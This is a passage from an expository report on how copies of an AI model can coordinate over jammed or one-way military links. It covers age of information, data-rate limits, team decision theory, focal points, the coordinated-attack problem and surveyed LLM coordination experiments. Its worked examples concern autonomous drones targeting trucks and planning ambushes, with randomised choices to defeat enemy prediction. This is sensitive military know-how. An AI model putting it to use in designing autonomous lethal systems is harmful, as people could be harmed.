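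The team's simulation of the same waters predicted almost no losses at 500 metres, but in the real trial 22% of packets were lost at 265 metres. The most encouraging result on lost messages also comes from a simulation, which is a reason for caution. Wengle and Varagnolo (2024), in *Improving Robustness and Deployability in Distributed MPC Formation Control*, simulated six vehicles keeping formation along a path. They cut the data rate the vehicles needed from about 22,500 bits per second to 1,600, mainly by rounding the numbers they sent more coarsely. The formation still held to within 5% of its radius when 70% of packets were lost. At about 520 bits per second, it missed that target until the vehicles updated more often with even coarser numbers.

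The vehicles coped with the losses because each packet contained a plan as well as a position. At 1,600 bits per second, a vehicle sent a new plan about every 2.7 seconds, and each plan covered the next 48 seconds. With 70% of packets lost, a neighbour would receive a new plan every nine seconds on average, and the chance of receiving none for 48 seconds is about 1 in 600. But the simulation dropped each packet independently, while a vehicle in a shadow zone can miss every packet for several minutes.

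Copies could send less by sharing only observations, because B can work out A's plan from what A has observed. Over a link that loses most packets, though, B may miss an observation that led to the plan and work out a different plan without noticing. A packet with A's finished plan is useful even if B missed everything before it, so A should send its plan when the link is bad and its observations when it is good.

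### Submarines on standing orders

Crewed submarines have relied on one-way links for decades. A missile submarine may stay submerged for two or three months, listening to broadcasts from shore and sending almost nothing. Its orders before departure cover where it may go, what it must avoid and what to do if the broadcasts stop. Navies number and repeat broadcast messages, so a crew that has received messages 41 and 43 knows that it has missed one. Copies that act on a shared list of reports could number them in the same way, so they could at least tell when one was missing.

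A very-low-frequency broadcast carries up to about 300 bits per second. Copies of the same model can use it to compress their text, which raises the rate to around 100 tokens a second. That is enough for a copy on shore to send a submerged copy everything it writes, though in practice a whole fleet shares the transmitter. The submerged copy also needs power. A computer drawing 5 kilowatts uses 120 kilowatt-hours a day, more than most electric cars' batteries hold. A nuclear submarine can spare that, but a battery-powered vehicle on a mission of several weeks probably can't, so it would have to run the model for short periods or use a smaller one.

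Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The crew must first establish that such an attack is why the broadcasts have stopped. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

How well standing orders work depends on what the crew knows about events since it left. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for days when American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to surface. The captain reportedly thought that war might have begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close he came to firing it, but in the best-known one another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Arkhipov had no more recent news than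 the captain but judged the same evidence differently. Three copies of one AI model with the same reports would be more likely to agree than three officers, so requiring all three to consent would give less protection.

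## Age of information and the cost of acting on old reports

The officers of B-59 had to judge whether a war had begun using news that was days old. Engineers measure this problem with the age of information, which Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced in 2012. If the newest report a receiver holds describes the world at time u, then at time t its age is

Δ(t) = t − u

The age of information grows by one second every second until a newer report arrives, then drops to the time since that report was made.

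### Age, delay and data rate

Age includes a message's latency and keeps growing after the message arrives. If A reports at 9.20 that the bridge is standing, B may receive the report a millisecond later, but at ten o'clock it is still 40 minutes old. If A sends a report every T seconds and each takes d seconds to arrive, the average age of B's information is

d + T/2

and it reaches d + T just before the next report arrives.

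A fast link lowers only d. Suppose A reports to B once an hour over a fibre that carries 400 billion bits per second. B's information is then half an hour old on average. If A instead sent a 20-token report every minute over a jammed radio link that carries only 200 bits per second, each report would take 1.7 seconds to send, and B's information would be about 32 seconds old on average.

A report's age is measured from the observation it describes, so every report has to carry the time of that observation. This matters most when messages pass through several machines. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) describes drones that each run a small language model and pass information to whichever drones are in range. Its design doesn't assume that any drone has a complete or synchronised view. A report may wait aboard one drone until another flies close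 enough to take it. If the report shows only when the last drone sent it, the receiver will underestimate its age.

### Why sending more can make reports older

The formula d + T/2 suggests that A should report as often as possible, but frequent reports can form a queue. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of the field, give the average age for a simple queue. Reports arise at random moments, each takes a random time to send, and the link sends them in the order they arose:

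average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

Here μ is the number of reports the link can send per second, and the load ρ is the number of reports that arise per second divided by μ.

Suppose the link can send one report a second on average. At a load of 0.1, the average age is 11 seconds, because a new report arises only once every ten seconds on average. If reports arose exactly every ten seconds, the average age would fall to about 6 seconds. Random gaps are worse because a few are very long, and B spends much of its time in those. At a load of 0.9, the average age is 10.2 seconds, because each report spends about ten seconds waiting and being sent before it reaches B. The lowest average age is about 3.5 seconds, at a load of 0.53, when the link is idle 47% of the time.

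Jamming can overload a link even when the load was well chosen. If A sends 0.53 reports a second and jamming halves the link's speed, A produces reports faster than the link can send them, and the queue grows for as long as the jamming lasts. B still receives a steady stream of reports, but they are increasingly out of date when they arrive.

The remedy is to drop old reports, since B no longer needs an earlier position for A once it has a newer one. The table uses formulas from Yates and colleagues to compare the age of information, in seconds, under four ways of running a link that takes one second on average to send a report.

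| Reports per second | All sent in order | Only the newest waits | Newest interrupts, random sending time | Newest interrupts, fixed sending time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 0.53 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | grows without limit | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | grows without limit | 2.1 | 1.2 | 30 |

Letting a new report interrupt the one being sent works best when sending times are random and the time already spent on a report does not reduce the expected time left. This is roughly true when jamming blocks most attempts and each new attempt has the same small chance of getting through. Interrupting works badly when every report takes exactly one second to send, because it wastes the part already sent. If five new reports arrived per second, fewer than one in 100 would finish. It is safer to let the current report finish and keep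 only the newest one waiting.

*On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) analyses an even simpler rule, under which the link accepts a report only when it is idle and discards all others. As reports become more frequent, this rule approaches the lowest average age that any single first-come-first-served link can reach. A sender that can see when its link is free can reach the same age without discarding any reports, by making a new observation whenever the link becomes free. That age is 2 seconds with random sending times and 1.5 seconds with fixed ones.

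Dropping old reports is a problem for copies, because they need every report to reach the same decisions separately or to rebuild each other's internal state. On an overloaded link, A has to choose between giving B the newest information and giving B a complete record. It could send the newest reports first and fill in the gaps when the link has spare capacity. It should also drop a report only when it has a newer one on the same subject. Otherwise, an update on A's fuel could displace the news about the bridge.

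Adding drones doesn't necessarily make information fresher. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulates drones that collect data from groups of sensors on the ground. The average age of information was 3.68 time steps with three drones serving 15 groups, and 3.67 with four drones serving 20. The age depended on the number of groups per drone, so a larger fleet helped only if each drone had fewer groups to serve. Only one of about ten thousand transmissions failed in these simulations, and a jammed fleet would lose far more.

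### From age to error

Suppose A sees an enemy truck that can move at up to 15 metres per second, and B acts on the report 30 seconds later. By then the truck could be anywhere within 450 metres of where A saw it, an area of 0.64 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the report's age, so after ten minutes it is 254 square kilometres. A drone whose camera covers a circle 100 metres in radius would see about 5% of the first area and almost none of the second.

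B can reduce its error by predicting where the truck has gone. If the truck is driving along a straight road and B knows its speed to within 1 metre per second, B can move its estimate 450 metres up the road and be wrong by at most 30 metres. To know the truck's position to within 100 metres, B needs a new report every 7 seconds without prediction and every 100 seconds with it.

A can send even fewer reports by running B's prediction itself and reporting only when the truck strays more than 100 metres from it. Copies are well suited to this because A can reproduce B's prediction by applying the same policy to the reports it has sent. As long as the link works, B can rely on a prediction from a ten-minute-old report to within about 100 metres, because A would have reported a larger error. Yates and colleagues note that age alone no longer determines the error when the timing of reports depends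 on what the sender sees. If the link fails without B noticing, B may keep trusting the prediction after the truck has strayed more than 100 metres from it.

How quickly an old report loses its value depends on what it describes. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, work this out for two cases. In the first, the quantity tends to return to a normal level, as the number of trucks at a depot might. The variance of the forecast error (its average square) after a time steps is

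v(a) = S² × (1 − r²ᵃ)

where S² is the quantity's ordinary variance and r is the fraction of a deviation that survives each step. With r = 0.8, the error variance is 36% of S² after one step and 93% after six. By then, the report is hardly better than knowing the usual number of trucks.

In the second case, a random walk, nothing pulls the quantity back. The variance grows in proportion to the report's age, so the typical error grows with the square root of the age. If a drifting boat is typically 10 metres from its expected position after one minute, it will typically be 100 metres off after 100 minutes. The third case is an unstable process, in which small deviations lead to larger ones. Yates and colleagues point out that the error then grows exponentially with age.

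### An opponent who expects to be predicted

An enemy driver may respond to forecasts, unlike trucks at a depot or drifting boats. Suppose the driver guesses that B will aim 450 metres up the road, and turns round as soon as A loses sight of the truck. B's aim point is then 900 metres from the truck. If B had aimed where A last saw the truck, the error would have been 450 metres. On open ground, the last known position is the only aim point that guarantees an error of no more than 450 metres, because the driver can go directly away from any other.

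If the driver always turned round, B would learn to expect that too. The driver does best to be unpredictable, for instance by choosing among four roads at random, so that B is right only one time in four. An enemy who has captured a copy of the weights can also compute B's forecast if it can guess B's context. B can limit the damage by making some choices with random numbers that the enemy doesn't have.

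Unpredictable movement also hinders the enemy, however, because a truck that turns round to avoid B is not delivering its ammunition. Sooner or later it has to drive towards the front, perhaps over the only bridge, so B may predict its destination quite well even if it can't predict the route. This helps somewhat in planning an ambush but very little in aiming a weapon at the truck now.

### Copies that agree because their news is equally old

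Shrestha and colleagues also show how identical agents come to believe different things. Their agents start with the same information, use the same forecasting rule and have the same chance of receiving an exact observation in each period. The observations arrive at random, so the agents' information differs in age. In their simulated example, each of six agents has a 15% chance per period, which implies that any two of them hold information of the same age only about 8% of the time. A and B would therefore usually hold information of different ages even if their links were equally good.

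Agreement between the agents can also be misleading. Take the quantity with r = 0.8 and let one agent's information be two steps older than the other's. If the ages are one and three steps, the average squared difference between the two forecasts is 0.38 S². If they are four and six steps, it falls to 0.10 S² because both forecasts have drifted towards the long-run average, even though both are much less accurate. Shrestha and colleagues call this "stale consensus". It happens only when the quantity returns to a normal level. In a random walk, the disagreement depends on the gap between the ages, not on how old both reports are.

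They warn that software coordinating several AI agents may treat stale consensus as reliable agreement, and recommend that it record the date of each agent's sources. They did not test this on AI systems, but the reasoning applies to A and B. If neither has heard anything about the bridge since six o'clock, both will assume that it is standing. B learns nothing from A's agreement, since an identical copy with the same old map could hardly conclude anything else.

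### Old reports that are still true

Plain age treats a report as worse simply because it is older, even if nothing has changed. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, proposed a measure that avoids this. It is zero while the receiver's estimate is right, and otherwise equals the time since the estimate became wrong:

Ω = δ × (t − s)

Here δ is 1 if the estimate is wrong and 0 if it is right, and s is the time the current error began. *Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) uses the same definition for receivers that can't confirm what has arrived.

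At 9.39, B's six o'clock report that the bridge is standing is 219 minutes old, but its age of incorrect information is zero. The bridge collapses at 9.40. At ten, when the convoy is due to leave, the report is 240 minutes old and its age of incorrect information is 20 minutes. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2020), a later paper with the same main title, argues that minimising plain age wastes transmissions on reports that give the receiver no new information. Under emission control, each of these transmissions would also give the enemy another chance to find A.

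Maatouk and colleagues show that if a sender can transmit as often as it likes over an unreliable link, always sending the latest state is best by either measure. The choice of measure matters when the sender has a limited power budget. A then has to know whether B is wrong, and it can't be sure of that if it doesn't know which reports got through the jamming.

### How long a report stays true

B can't see whether the bridge is still standing, but it can estimate the chance. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it still holds when B acts is

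P = e^(−λ × (age when B decides + wait before B acts))

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use this formula to separate two sources of error, the age of a report at the time of the decision and the wait that follows. Newer reports reduce only the first, and the paper calls the resulting limit the "freshness ceiling".

Suppose the enemy destroys any given bridge in the area once every ten hours on average. If B relies on the six o'clock report, the chance that the bridge is still standing at ten is 67%. If B decides at 9.30 using a brand-new report, the chance is 95%. If the route has three such bridges, the chances that all of them are still standing fall to 30% and 86%. Only news that arrives after 9.30 and before the trucks are committed can reduce the remaining risk.

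Merimi and colleagues tested language models on invented decisions of this kind. In one, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces work on a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. In a test with 128 decisions, later news made half of them wrong. Models that received no later news got exactly 50% right, which the test's design made almost certain. Once they received the decisive notice, the three models in this test changed their decision in 91% to 100% of cases.

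The harder task was keeping a good decision when related news didn't affect it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all 64 such decisions, Qwen3-235B kept 41% and the much smaller Ministral 8B kept 19%. The two weaker models abandoned every decision where the disruption would end before the activity began. These were synthetic tests with short, clear notices, so the exact rates wouldn't carry over to a war. But the results suggest that a model small enough for a drone might receive fresh news in time and still make its decision worse.

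Each time a model made a decision, Merimi and colleagues also had it list three to eight events that would overturn that decision. Software then forwarded only the news that best matched these "watch conditions", delivering 92% of the decisive notices and 20 of 96 misleading ones. Matching the news against all the background information delivered every decisive notice but also 89 misleading ones. Two copies might not need to send each other such a list. If A had B's six o'clock context and knew about the convoy, it could write B's watch conditions itself and look out for them.

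### The minimum data rate for control

B's decision about the convoy needs one short message. Continuous control, such as steering a drone that would otherwise tip over, needs a steady flow of information because the error keeps growing. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit this version to Nair and Evans:

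R > Σ log₂|ηᵢ|

R is the number of bits per time interval, and each ηᵢ is the factor by which one kind of error grows per interval if left uncorrected. The sum includes only errors that don't die out by themselves.

Suppose A steers a drone by radio, and the drone's sideways error doubles every second. If A knows the error to within a range 1 metre wide, a second later that range is 2 metres wide. A one-bit report of which half contains the error narrows it back to 1 metre. At one bit per second, the uncertainty never shrinks. At two bits per second, it halves every second. At one bit every two seconds, it doubles every two seconds and exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds, however A steers.

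If the drone has a second error that quadruples every second, A needs more than three bits per second, one for the first error and two for the second. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that the minimum depends only on the product of the growth factors, here 2 × 4 = 8. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), researchers have proved similar results for systems with noise and shown that the same formula holds for keeping a nonlinear system, such as a real aircraft, close to a steady state. Zampieri's overview, *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (2007), describes how the data rate also limits how well a controller can perform once the system is stable.

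These minimums are low. A link that jamming has reduced to 20 bits per second could in theory control an error that doubles every second, but not one that doubles every 20 milliseconds, which needs more than 50 bits per second. The minimum is no lower for copies, because the theorem already assumes that both ends know exactly how the errors grow, and the bits carry the part that neither end can predict.

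Lost messages also limit remote control. If the error doubles every second and reports are sent once a second, a run of k lost reports multiplies the squared error by 4ᵏ. Such a run has a probability of about pᵏ, where p is the chance of losing a report, so it contributes roughly (4p)ᵏ to the average squared error. If p is 20%, this contribution shrinks as runs get longer. If p is 30%, it grows, and the average has no limit even if every report that arrives lets A correct the error completely. Against a jammer that blocks a third of the messages, the drone has to correct such errors with its own sensors and computer, and A can use the link for things that change more slowly, such as the destination.

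## Acting together without a message

Copies that have lost contact can still rely on what they shared beforehand, including their policy. A small example shows how well they can coordinate this way when each sees something different.

### Two bridges

An enemy column is equally likely to attack at the north bridge or the south bridge. A and B each get a brief look and independently identify the right bridge with probability p. They stop the column only if both go to the right bridge.

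If each copy acts on its own sighting and is right with probability p, both are right with probability p². If they have agreed to go north whatever they see, they succeed half the time. The fixed plan is therefore better when p² is below one half, or p is below about 0.71. For example, two copies that are each right 70% of the time would both be right only 49% of the time.

A working link lets them pool their sightings. If the sightings agree, they go there. If the sightings differ, either bridge is equally likely, so they pick one together and are right half the time. Their chance of success is

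p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

A single bit from A to B does just as well, because B can ignore its own sighting and go where A goes. The bit is valuable because it puts both copies in the same place, and B's sighting adds nothing. If the bit arrives with probability q, and B otherwise trusts its own eyes, the chance of success is

qp + (1 − q)p²

| Chance that a sighting is right | Each trusts its own | Fixed plan | Bit arrives half the time | Bit always arrives |
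|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | 50% | 48% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 50% | 86% | 90% |

At p = 0.6, even a link that works half the time is no reason to give up the fixed plan.

The example treats the two sightings as independent, but copies interpret what they see with the same weights and may make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their sightings is ρ, silent copies that act on what they see succeed with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). This is the formula for the lossy link with ρ in place of q, so a correlation of 0.5 helps as much here as a link that works half the time. Shared mistakes help only because both copies have to be in the same place.

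Real sightings also vary in quality. Suppose each copy sees the enemy clearly 60% of the time and otherwise sees nothing. A copy that guesses when it sees nothing is right 80% of the time, so two of them both get it right 64% of the time. They do better if they agree on a default, such as going north unless they clearly see the enemy in the south. They then always succeed when the attack comes in the north, and succeed in the south only if both see clearly, so they succeed 68% of the time overall. If only A can send a message, they succeed 80% of the time, because A has to choose where to go without knowing what B saw. If both can report before either moves, they succeed 92% of the time.

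### One decision-maker with gaps in its memory

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such problems in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members want the same outcome but have different information. Each member needs a rule that turns what it observes into an action, and the problem is to find the best combination of rules. In the bridge example, each copy has four possible rules: follow its sighting, go against it, always go north or always go south. That makes 16 combinations, and none does better than the larger of p² and one half.

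Brandenburger and La Mura report in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (2011) that Marschak and Radner noticed that a team without communication is formally the same as one person with gaps in memory. A and B are like a commander who looks at the river from one hill, forgets what was there, and then looks from another. This describes copies better than it describes two officers, because the same policy decides in both places. But sharing a policy isn't enough, because each copy still has to choose without the information observed by the other.

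Brandenburger and La Mura also prove that a shared coin cannot help such a team if each member knows its role. If A and B choose between two plans by watching the same coin, their average result lies between the results of the two plans, so always using the better plan is at least as good.

The proof assumes that the bridge is chosen at random. An enemy who knows that A and B always go north will attack in the south and win every time. If A and B instead choose the bridge using a list of random numbers that both stored before separating, they succeed half the time whatever the enemy does, unless it captures the list. If they tossed separate coins, they would succeed only a quarter of the time.

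### Plans that cover every possible history

Most missions involve a long series of decisions, each of which changes what happens next. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) models such problems as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. The world is in some state that the agents may not be able to see. At each step, every agent makes its own observation and acts, and their combined actions determine the next state and a reward that all agents share. An agent's plan assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might have made.

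The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. If an agent makes one of two observations at each of five steps, it can face 62 different observation histories. With two possible actions after each history, each agent has 2⁶² possible plans, and two agents have about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of plans.

Some methods avoid checking every pair of plans, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method is fast on all such problems. If one agent sees the whole state, finding the best plan takes time that grows as a polynomial (a fixed power) of the problem's size. If one agent sees only part of the state, the known exact methods can take exponential time. With two or more agents that see different things, the problem is complete for the class NEXP, so it provably has no polynomial-time solution and most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

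The proof uses a puzzle that also shows how being copies helps. Two agents have to tile a large grid under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent learns the position of one square, but not the other agent's, and chooses a tile for it. They lose if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. If they could talk, they would only need to agree on two tiles that fit together. Without talking, they can be sure of not losing only if both choose from the same valid tiling of the whole grid, even though each places only one tile. Twenty bits are enough to name one square in a grid of a million, so the agents can receive very short inputs and still need to share a very large tiling.

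Two different programs might each find a valid tiling and still lose because their tilings don't match. Copies that run the same method in the same way find the same tiling. However, being copies doesn't make a tiling easier to find, so for large problems they would have to find one before they separate.

A language model's weights can serve as a compact contingency plan because they produce some answer to any history of events, which is more cases than a book of written orders can cover. But training doesn't guarantee that copies in two places will give compatible answers. The ten pairs of radios learned to share channels without messages because they trained together on that task.

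*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty of decentralised problems to the lack of a common belief about the state, and notes that a channel which makes all observations public removes this difficulty. A partial link may not remove it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found special classes of these problems that are much easier, some solvable in polynomial time, but adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied. One likely reason is that agents with a limited link also have to plan what to send and when.

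### Planning from what both copies know

If A and B, like the trading programs in London and Paris, act only on reports old enough to have reached both, each ignores its newest information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how agents can use both old and new information. An imaginary coordinator sees only what all the agents know. It gives each agent a "prescription", a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might privately observe. Each agent then applies its rule to what it has seen.

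Nayyar and colleagues prove that the best coordinator does as well as the best pair of plans for the original problem. Planning becomes easier because the coordinator can consider each value of the common information separately. In their smallest example, two agents share one yes-or-no observation, and each also has a private one. There are 256 pairs of plans to compare, but the coordinator compares only 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the shared observation, or 32 in all.

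Copies don't need a separate coordinator, because each can compute both prescriptions from the shared record and then apply its own. Private observations must not influence the computation of the prescriptions. One way to ensure this is for each vehicle to compute them in a second instance whose context contains only the shared record.

Fog at the bridges shows why the first step has to use common information. Suppose sightings are normally right 90% of the time but only 60% in fog. If both copies receive a fog warning, they switch to the fixed plan and succeed half the time. If only A receives it, B will still follow its own sighting. The copies would then succeed 30% of the time if A went north regardless and 36% if A followed its own sighting, so A should act as if it had never heard the warning, even though it knows that both would do better on the fixed plan.

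The prescriptions get longer as the delay grows. If A and B exchange all their observations with a delay of three steps, each has up to three that the other hasn't received. If each observation is a yes or no, a prescription then has to cover eight cases. With a delay of ten steps it has to cover about 1,000, and with a delay of 30 steps about a billion.

### Copies that must do different things

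At the bridges, both copies had to go to the same place. If one defender were enough, one copy could go to each bridge, and they would succeed every time without looking. But two copies with the same context, policy and random numbers choose the same bridge, so they need something that tells them apart.

Brandenburger and La Mura analyse a two-step task for two workers, neither of whom knows who goes first. The team gets 4 points if the workers do the steps in the right order, 1 if both do the first step, and nothing if the worker who goes first does the second step.

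| What the workers have | Average points |
|---|---|
| Identical rule, no random numbers | 1 |
| A separate fair coin each | 1.25 |
| A separate coin each, two-thirds for the first step | 1.33 |
| Two coins that always land on opposite sides | 2 |
| Numbers that say who goes first | 4 |

Coins help here, though they didn't at the bridges, because the workers don't know their roles. But even with the oppositely matched coins, the wrong worker goes first half of the time. Giving each worker a number that both know solves the problem completely and takes one bit.

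The need for identifying numbers grows with the size of the group. If ten identical drones each pick one of ten trucks using the same input and the same random numbers, all ten attack the same truck. With independent random numbers, they hit about 65% of the trucks on average, and the chance that every drone picks a different truck is about 1 in 2,800. If the drones are numbered 1 to 10 and sort the trucks in the same order, each can attack the truck whose position matches its number. A shared random seed lets them shuffle the assignment each time, so the enemy can't predict which drone will attack which truck.

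An operator can easily put a number in each copy's context before launch, but planning for losses that the other drones don't know about is harder. The copies also need to agree on the order of the trucks, which they may see from different sides. Without numbers, copies of today's models struggle, as expected, to make different choices. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that several small models did well when copies had to match but very badly when they had to differ.

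### Matching without an agreement

If A and B never discussed which bridge should be the default, they can still look for an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. If A and B ignore their sightings and each pick a bridge at random, they succeed only a quarter of the time. A focal point raises that to half, the same as an agreement would.

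Copies should find the same focal point more often than strangers because they have the same sense of what stands out. But a rule like "take the first bridge on the list" fails if A's list starts in the north and B's in the south. "Take the bridge nearer the coast" would be safer. Other-play, a method Sinishaw and colleagues mention, addresses such mismatches by training agents not to depend on labels that might differ between them.

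A signal is useful only if both sides read it the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who has to guess the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly. The light could mean cat or dog, and neither is more natural, so strangers do better by removing the wall and earning a sure 5 points. Players who already share a convention can use the light and earn 10. If the chance that both read the light the same way is r, using it earns 20r − 10 points on average, so copies should rely on it only if r is above 75%.

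In these games the players want the same thing. When copies have competing goals, each can still reason that the other will reach the same conclusion, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Suppose A and B each have orders to protect only their own vehicle, and each can share an air-defence battery or claim it. If both share, each gets 3 points. If both claim, each gets 1. If only one claims, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Claiming is better whatever the other copy does. But if both are bound to choose alike, the only possible outcomes are 3 points each or 1 point each, so both should share.

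But their contexts differ, so they may not choose alike. If they choose alike with probability r, sharing earns 3r on average and claiming earns r + 5(1 − r), so sharing is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this calculation because A's choice doesn't cause B's, and B may have decided already. Defenders reply that two copies that accept this objection get 1 point each instead of 3.

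In program equilibrium, a related idea, each program reads the other's code before choosing. A program could then share safely by sharing only with an exact copy of itself. This guarantee is weak for language models because their choices also depend on their contexts.

### Common knowledge over a lossy link

A default or a convention works best when it is common knowledge, meaning that both copies know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can create common knowledge. Its example is two generals who win only if they attack together and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

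Suppose two generals could guarantee a joint attack by exchanging some number of messages, any of which might be lost. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it was lost, so the last message was unnecessary. By the same argument, so was the one before it, and so on down to none. But the generals can't arrange an attack with no messages, so no number of messages is enough. Each message that arrives adds at most one more level of "A knows that B knows".

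*A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals have no plan to attack at the start. Copies can start with a plan. Their orders and weights are common knowledge from the moment they separate, because every copy knows that every other copy started with them. But they can't change the plan with complete certainty over a jammed link. At 9.40, A can warn B not to send the convoy, but no series of warnings and replies will make the cancellation common knowledge.

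The result rules out certainty, but A and B can usually manage without it. In the bridge example, with p = 0.9 and a link that works 99% of the time, they succeed 89.9% of the time, compared with 90% with a perfect link. The gap matters more when one of them acting alone would be a disaster, and in that case they can use a secret random number to limit the risk.

In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) analyse a method in which two generals exchange messages for R rounds. One of them secretly draws a key k between 1 and R and includes it in the messages. Each general keeps a count that starts at 0, rises to 1 when they hear the other's orders, to 2 when they learn that the other has reached 1, and so on. A general attacks if their count is at least k. The two counts never differ by more than one, so at most one value of k can make one general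 attack without the other.

The chance that one general attacks alone is at most 1/R, where R is the number of rounds, or 5% with 20 rounds. This holds even if the enemy chooses which messages to block, as long as it can't read the key. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a lower chance. However, a few blocked messages can keep both generals' counts low, and then often neither will attack.

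### What entanglement can add

Measurements on entangled particles can't carry a message, but their results can match in ways that no shared list of random numbers can reproduce, and this occasionally helps a team. In Brandenburger and La Mura's example, two distant traders, Ann and Bob, are each given one of three assets at random and must choose one of two markets to sell it in. If they sell different assets in the same market, they earn m. If they sell the same asset in the same market, they compete and lose a larger amount M. If they sell in different markets, they earn nothing.

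When M is large, the best ordinary plan never risks a collision. Ann uses market 1 except when she has asset Z, and Bob uses market 2 except when he has Z. They go to the same market with different assets in four of the nine equally likely cases, so they earn 4/9 of m on average. If they share a pair of entangled particles, each trader measures one in a way that depends on the asset and picks the market by the result. They then always go to different markets when they have the same asset, and go to the same market three times out of four when they have different assets. This earns them (6/9) × (3/4) = 1/2 of m on average, an eighth more than the ordinary plan, though neither learns which asset the other holds.

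Entanglement would not help at the two bridges. A and B gain by making the same choice, whatever each of them sees, and no correlation that works without a message can beat the larger of p² and one half. Entanglement helps only when the agents should match in some situations and differ in others, and neither knows which situation they are in.

High-frequency trading looked like a natural use for quantum telepathy because trading programs act in less time than light takes to travel between exchanges, as Ding and Jiang (2024) note in *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy*. *Quantum Telepathy* (2026) describes a scheme for the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, whose servers are 188 microseconds apart at the speed of light, but calls its trading scenario a toy model.

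Zhu, Pankovich and colleagues (2026) used real price records to test whether entanglement helps separated programs coordinate their trades, in *Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games*. Two simulated programs traded three technology stocks on three exchanges, on twenty days when prices moved sharply. The cost of colliding and the benefit of trading different stocks were both too small for entanglement to beat the best ordinary plan by any measurable amount. Entanglement did 8% better than that plan only after the researchers added 1,862 artificial trading opportunities to 359 real ones and raised the collision penalty to $200, from a highest measured cost of $2.60. All of the researchers work for IonQ, which builds quantum computers and so had an interest in a better result.

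The hardware is also far from ready for a battlefield. Researchers have entangled quantum memories over 25 to 35 km of installed fibre, but too slowly for trading, according to Zhu and colleagues. A and B are 300 km apart with no fibre between them, so they would have to carry their entangled pairs in moving vehicles and keep them intact for hours.

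## Experiments with language-model copies that cannot share everything

Researchers have tested copies of current language models on simpler versions of the problems that A and B face. Most of these tests are short games or puzzles, some in which the copies cannot exchange messages and some in which they have a channel that always works.

### Matching without a message

Sinishaw and colleagues had copies of one model play about 53,000 one-shot games. The copies chose simultaneously, without messages or memory of earlier games. Each copy was given the payoffs and told that the others ran the same model. The 13 models were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 smaller open models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

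The scores compare the copies with players at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In one game, two copies want to match but prefer different options. If both choose left, one earns 3 and the other 2. If both choose right, the payoffs are reversed, and if they differ, neither earns anything. At the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each picks its favourite three times in five. They then match 48% of the time, and each earns 1.2 on average. A pair of copies scores 0 if it earns this average, 1 if it always matches, and −1 if it gets the worst possible result.

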